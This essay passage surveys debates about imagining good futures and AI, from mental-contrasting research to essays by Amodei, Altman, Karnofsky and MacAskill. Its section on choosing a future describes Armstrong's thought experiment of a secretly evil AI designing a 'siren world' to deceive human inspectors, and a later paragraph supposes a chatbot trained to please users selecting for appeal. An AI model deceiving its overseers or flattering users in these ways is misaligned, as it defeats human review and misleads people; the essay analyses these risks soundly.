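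Trials usually combine mental contrasting with a plan of the form "if the obstacle comes up, I will do this". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions on Goal Attainment* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 results from such trials, with almost 16,000 participants. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, so a typical person who used the technique did better than about 63% of those who did not. The effect can be smaller when the technique is used on a larger scale. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec and colleagues, 2020) tested exercises of this kind on students in some 250 online courses. Planning ahead made students more active in the first few weeks but no more likely to finish.

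Fernando and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to whole societies in *Functions of Utopia*. In their first study, people who were more given to utopian thinking were more willing to criticize their society and try to change it, but also more inclined to use the ideal as an escape. In the second, the researchers prompted some people to think about an ideal society, which strengthened their intentions to criticize and change the real one. A third study indicated that mental contrasting was responsible, because the prompt worked when people first imagined the ideal and then compared their own society with it.

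This is the most direct evidence against Yudkowsky's warning, because the participants imagined a better world rather than a better job. But they reported what they intended to do, and people who intend to change society often don't follow through. They also spent a few minutes on their utopias, whereas Yudkowsky worried about people who keep returning to theirs.

The study also makes Yudkowsky's advice about comparison look less safe. He wanted people to compare the present with the past because comparing it with an ideal makes them dissatisfied. But dissatisfaction helps move people to change things. Someone who thinks only about how much better life is than it was in 1700 may be content and see no reason to act. Comparing the present with an ideal seems to do harm when people respond by going back to imagining the ideal, and good when it leads them to look for something to fix.

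One of Yudkowsky's commenters drew nearly this distinction in 2009, between concrete scenarios that make people work to bring them about and those that make them drift off, thinking "yeah, that would be fun". The difference depends on whether the person goes on to think about what stands in the way and what they could do about it next, not on the amount of detail. A detailed picture of a world without dementia could lead a reader to look up which part of the disease researchers understand least and whether they need volunteers for a trial, or it could lead the reader to spend evening after evening imagining that world.

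## Whether to describe the good future that AI might bring

Yudkowsky's warning is about what people imagine for themselves, but some of his readers wanted to know what to tell everyone else. The reader who had brought up marriages and a grandfather's dementia thought the public mattered because ordinary people in rich countries could vote for a good future or help pay for it. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The reader thought anyone who described this to the public would sound crazy.

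Another commenter replied that effective campaigning for technology could be very dangerous, and doubted that people who needed detailed predictions to stay motivated, not just to get started, would be much use except as donors. The first reader was not persuaded, arguing that if the great changes came through many companies and governments, as Robin Hanson expected, a small group of enthusiasts could only watch, while a large movement might have some influence. The reader admitted that such a movement might also make worse decisions.

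Yudkowsky's post warns against daydreaming about a good future, whereas this dispute is mostly about describing one to win support or choosing one as a goal. A daydream mainly harms the dreamer, but a description can mislead the public or put them off, and a badly chosen goal could harm everyone. Later writers reached their conclusions about persuasion and goals without drawing on "Seduced by Imagination".

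### Why other people's utopias put readers off

Yudkowsky feared that a well-described utopia would be too attractive. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports the opposite problem, that descriptions of utopia tend not to appeal to people. He collected some descriptions, wrote others himself, and asked several hundred people online to rate them. All averaged below 4 out of 5.

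Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict, which people need more than they realize. Friends bond over shared difficulties, for example, and jokes are often at someone's expense. Utopias sound homogeneous because any particular way of spending the day appeals to only a small part of the population. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't list, and notice only that something is missing. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but when he pictured the place, he saw fake smiles and people wondering in the middle of a tennis game what the point of their lives was.

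An author can avoid this by describing freedom instead of daily life, as the description that scored best in Karnofsky's survey did. In it, everyone can afford whatever they want and do as they like, as long as they don't interfere with anyone else. But such a world is hard to picture, so it doesn't move people much either.

Karnofsky cites Orwell on dullness and does not mention Yudkowsky, but his survey findings fit Yudkowsky's guess that an imagined world is a trap mainly for someone it suits too well. A world built around one person's tastes will strike most other people as homogeneous, so publishing it will probably neither harm nor recruit many of them. The survey does not rule out the danger, because Yudkowsky was worried about a small minority, and a description that averages 3 out of 5 may still captivate a few readers.

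The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains instead that detailed utopias are too small. He calls them concrete utopias, and one of his examples is a friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined great apes discussing whether to evolve into humans and listing plentiful bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right, but they would have missed nearly everything else. Carlsmith does not mind people using concrete utopias to feel that a better world is possible, so long as nobody takes them for forecasts. The reader of Yudkowsky's who wanted a monkey with a million bananas had similarly suggested picturing the bananas while knowing that the future will probably be different, and reasoning that it should be even better.

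Carlsmith contrasts these with sublime utopias, which present a good future as far beyond present understanding. Such visions can lose all content. For example, a heaven where people see their families again is easier to want than an eternal union with God that no finite mind can grasp. He suggests starting from the best moments of one's own life, when everything seemed more vivid and more important than usual. Those moments show that experience can be at least that good, and he sees no reason to think human brains have come anywhere near the limit.

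Carlsmith makes a fairly modest case for thinking about a good future. He considers the possibility of a profoundly good future a basic fact about humanity's situation, and thinks people should know what is at stake when they make decisions. He would leave the details to a wiser and safer species, and says that the work for now is to protect the possibility. He also discusses the objections that people who believed they were building paradise have murdered those who stood in the way, and that attention to an imagined future can turn into greed or neglect of the present. The worry about neglect is close to Yudkowsky's, but Carlsmith refers readers to him only on how hard it is to make a utopia appealing.

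A sublime utopia has almost as little detail as a vague hope, but it stirs much stronger feelings. Yudkowsky wanted people to have a light at the end of the tunnel without drifting "away from their bodies into that light", and a sublime utopia offers little besides inspiration. If Oettingen and Mayer are right that hazy fantasies reduce effort as much as detailed ones, its lack of detail doesn't protect people from that effect.

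Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what could give life meaning once technology has made human effort unnecessary. He told The Independent that he hoped people would become "more broad-minded" about what they might want, because they will eventually have to decide where to steer the world. The book is the kind of enquiry Yudkowsky had wanted from Hanson, and it starts from a problem with the good future rather than its attractions.

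### What the heads of AI companies describe

Many people working on AI safety had meanwhile stopped talking about good futures. *Positive visions for AI* says the movement began with Yudkowsky and others discussing how to colonize the universe. It says the movement's hopes shrank as AI came closer because people who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, those who worked on policy did not want to look weird, and progress in AI drew attention to practical research.

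In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained why he had avoided talking about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, while the risks depended more on what people did, so talking about risks was more useful. He also thought that an AI company praising AI sounds like a propagandist. He disliked it when leaders in the field talked like prophets bringing salvation, and he thought a science-fiction tone made most people take the subject less seriously. He wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own business. The wording resembles Yudkowsky's, but Amodei was worried about the effects of salesmanship rather than daydreaming.

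He then wrote a long essay because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people and they needed something to fight for. He made it detailed because he thought a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. In the future he describes, powerful AI defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. He says that most of the details could be wrong and that he wants to capture the flavour of what will happen, which is a reasonable defence.

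The essay is generally more detailed where Amodei knows more. On biology, a field he has worked in, he gives an argument that readers can check. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make them, often years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general editing tool. He infers that such discoveries depend on talent, and that AI could increase their rate at least tenfold. On how people will earn a living, he mentions a universal basic income and a few stranger possibilities, and says that nobody has yet imagined the answer well. This is roughly consistent with Yudkowsky's rule that a belief should be no more detailed than the information behind it.

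Amodei also explains what would slow progress down. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some data do not exist yet. A reader therefore imagines the outcome together with the obstacles, as in mental contrasting. But most readers can do nothing about how fast cells grow, so they have less to act on than a student who pictures a job application they haven't written yet.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei looked back on the earlier essay and found it odd that neither AI enthusiasts nor safety advocates had managed to offer people something inspiring. He devoted the new essay to the risks.

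Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the future more soothingly in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He made it sound less alien by writing that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while scientists may go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonize space the next. Altman also expects people to get used to each new wonder and start asking for the next, just as Yudkowsky's peasant gets used to streets of gold. Yudkowsky took this as a reason utopias disappoint, but Altman finds it reassuring because it means enormous change will feel manageable to live through.

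In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his views but objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman does say that people must first solve the problem of getting AI systems to do what humanity really wants over the long term. But he discusses this problem only briefly, near the end of an essay full of marvels, and a reader could easily mistake it for a formality.

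Three months later, Altman (2025) used the good future more directly, as an argument for building data centres, a use that had made Amodei nervous. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. Nobody would want to choose between them, he said, "so let's go build". The cure for cancer may well come, but a reader can't tell from the description whether it needs ten gigawatts, or whether Altman chose these two examples because nobody could oppose them.

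Altman has since become more doubtful about how much anyone can foresee. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said it was hard to have strong intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, partly so that people can still make good predictions. In 2009, Yudkowsky treated not knowing what comes next as one of the pleasures of a good future. Not knowing is only a pleasure for people who can justifiably expect the surprises to be pleasant, and Altman was not very confident that they would be.

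In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), published by Google DeepMind's institute, Stephen Cave, an academic from outside the company, makes a case for utopian thinking. He argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AI. He calls for a pragmatic utopianism with some humility, mindful of what the twentieth century's utopians did.

### Choosing a future to aim at

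Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in 2014 why choosing the most attractive future can go badly wrong. He imagined a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but can act only by proposing future worlds, each with a reliable plan for creating it. People inspect the worlds and approve the one they like. The AI's best strategy is to design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in parts too complicated for anyone to check.

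Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are among the possible futures whether or not anybody designs them, so a search through all possible futures for the one that best passes inspection could find one. It might also find what he called a marketing world, which is perfectly suited to impressing the inspector but need not conceal any deliberate evil. People in a marketing world might do nothing but announce how happy they are in case somebody is watching, which people in a truly good world would not do.

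How much this matters depends on how far a future's apparent quality can differ from its real quality. Suppose that apparent quality is real quality plus an independent error, and that real quality and the error follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero. A future that looks ten points better than average will then, on average, be about five points better. Choosing the most attractive future would still be sensible, though the result would tend to be worse than it looked. Armstrong's argument requires errors that can grow much larger than the real differences between futures, which could happen if a clever designer or an enormous search found what fools the inspector.

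Armstrong therefore recommends a less extensive search. People could take the first acceptable future they find, or consider only the results of decisions they actually face. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 futures, or about 33.5 million. He thinks a marketing world is unlikely among so few, provided none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval. However, a smaller search may also miss the best futures.

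Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's word "eutopia", but his idea came from a proposal about AI goals by the researcher Paul Christiano. Still, the siren world that he thinks would fool him is much like Yudkowsky's world without textbooks. It looks wrong and frightening at first, but also slightly intriguing. The longer he looks, the more he seems to learn about his own values, and every doubt turns into a new confirmation. Yudkowsky's world also offended Yudkowsky at first and later changed his mind. He told other authors to take this as a good sign, but if Armstrong is right, a deceptive world would have the same effect.

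The comparison has limits. A daydreamer tries out a few dozen worlds, not trillions, and is unlikely to hit by chance on one that hides vast suffering. The dreamer keeps whatever is pleasant to think about, which is a milder kind of selection. The harm Yudkowsky warns about also does not depend on a mistake about the imagined world. Even if that world were as good as it looks, the dreamer would still be neglecting the real one.

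The philosopher William MacAskill wants to avoid choosing a final destination. He told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that the vision of a good society shared by humans and trillions of AIs was "just a void", and that he had no clue what it would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for a viatopia, a state of society from which people are on track to reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Lost hikers may not know where they should end up, but they know higher ground will give them a better view. For society, the higher ground might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

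MacAskill rejects utopian blueprints because past generations were confident about theirs and were wrong in ways that seem obvious to their descendants. He also rejects solving only the most urgent problem at a time, since powerful AI will raise many huge problems at once and people will need some way to rank them. It is not clear that viatopia settles whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down so that people can become wiser and safer first, because his list includes both wealth and safety without ranking them. Viatopia does suggest preferring the choice that leaves more good futures open, and by that test an irreversible disaster would be worse than a delay.

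The objection Yudkowsky raised in "Visualizing Eutopia" against his own early plans is stronger. It also applies to MacAskill, who has a procedure for finding the answer but, as he admits, no idea what the answer looks like. To know that a society is on track for an excellent future, somebody must be able to recognize at least a few excellent futures, if only to check that deliberation is not leading away from all of them. Rough sketches would be enough, and several incompatible ones would be better than one, since nobody would be tempted to build them all.

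Michael Nielsen's *The Unimagined Good* (2026) does not discuss utopias, but it points out that people sometimes invent new kinds of good, which is a reason to expect any sketch of utopia to be incomplete. In 379 the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery altogether, which was almost unthinkable in his time, and nearly everyone ignored him. A utopia written by one of his contemporaries would probably have included slaves. Nielsen also thinks that new moral ideas come more often from long, close contact with a particular problem than from grand theories. Joyce Roush, an American nurse who gave a kidney to a stranger in 1999, had spent years asking bereaved families about organ donation and had been present at more than a thousand deaths. If this is how people discover new goods, someone who wants to improve on today's utopias may learn more from work like hers than from imagining the future.

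### Writing a utopia for oneself

Viatopia is probably too vague to daydream about, which makes it safe in Yudkowsky's sense but also a poor answer to the reader who wanted something to tell John and Jane Public. In October 2025, Jan Wehner instead recommended that people worried about AI write detailed utopias for themselves. The visions he read on a course about AI strategy had put him off, and he had at first thought that everyone should concentrate on avoiding doom.

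Wehner changed his mind for several reasons. One was that someone who thinks only about survival may accept a solution that permanently builds today's moral mistakes into AI. Imagining a future in which AI does all the work also made him realize how much he valued contributing something himself. Turning a fear into a goal gave him new ideas, since he found it easier to think of ways to give everyone access to AI than of ways to stop a few people from monopolizing its power. He also expected hope to be a healthier motive than dread and less likely to lead to burnout.

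These are mostly benefits of doing the exercise once. Wehner answered questions about a good week in his life twenty years from now and about the world that 2.7 billion new people would need. He then used his notes to write a story with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about a day in that future. He recommends that readers write their own personalized science fiction in the same way. He does not cite Yudkowsky, who had advised against almost exactly this kind of imagining, in which a seductive world is made to fit one person. Yudkowsky had to invent his world by himself, but a chatbot can supply pleasant details whenever the dreamer asks. If it has learned to please its users, it may select for appeal much as Armstrong's search does.

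As a safeguard, Wehner tells people who imagine only nice futures to look for what might block them, which is close to mental contrasting. But he offers this as advice for those readers, not as the second half of the exercise. Someone who has just written about a lovely day in 2045 could, in the same sitting, list what would have to change before that day could happen and choose one item to work on the next morning.
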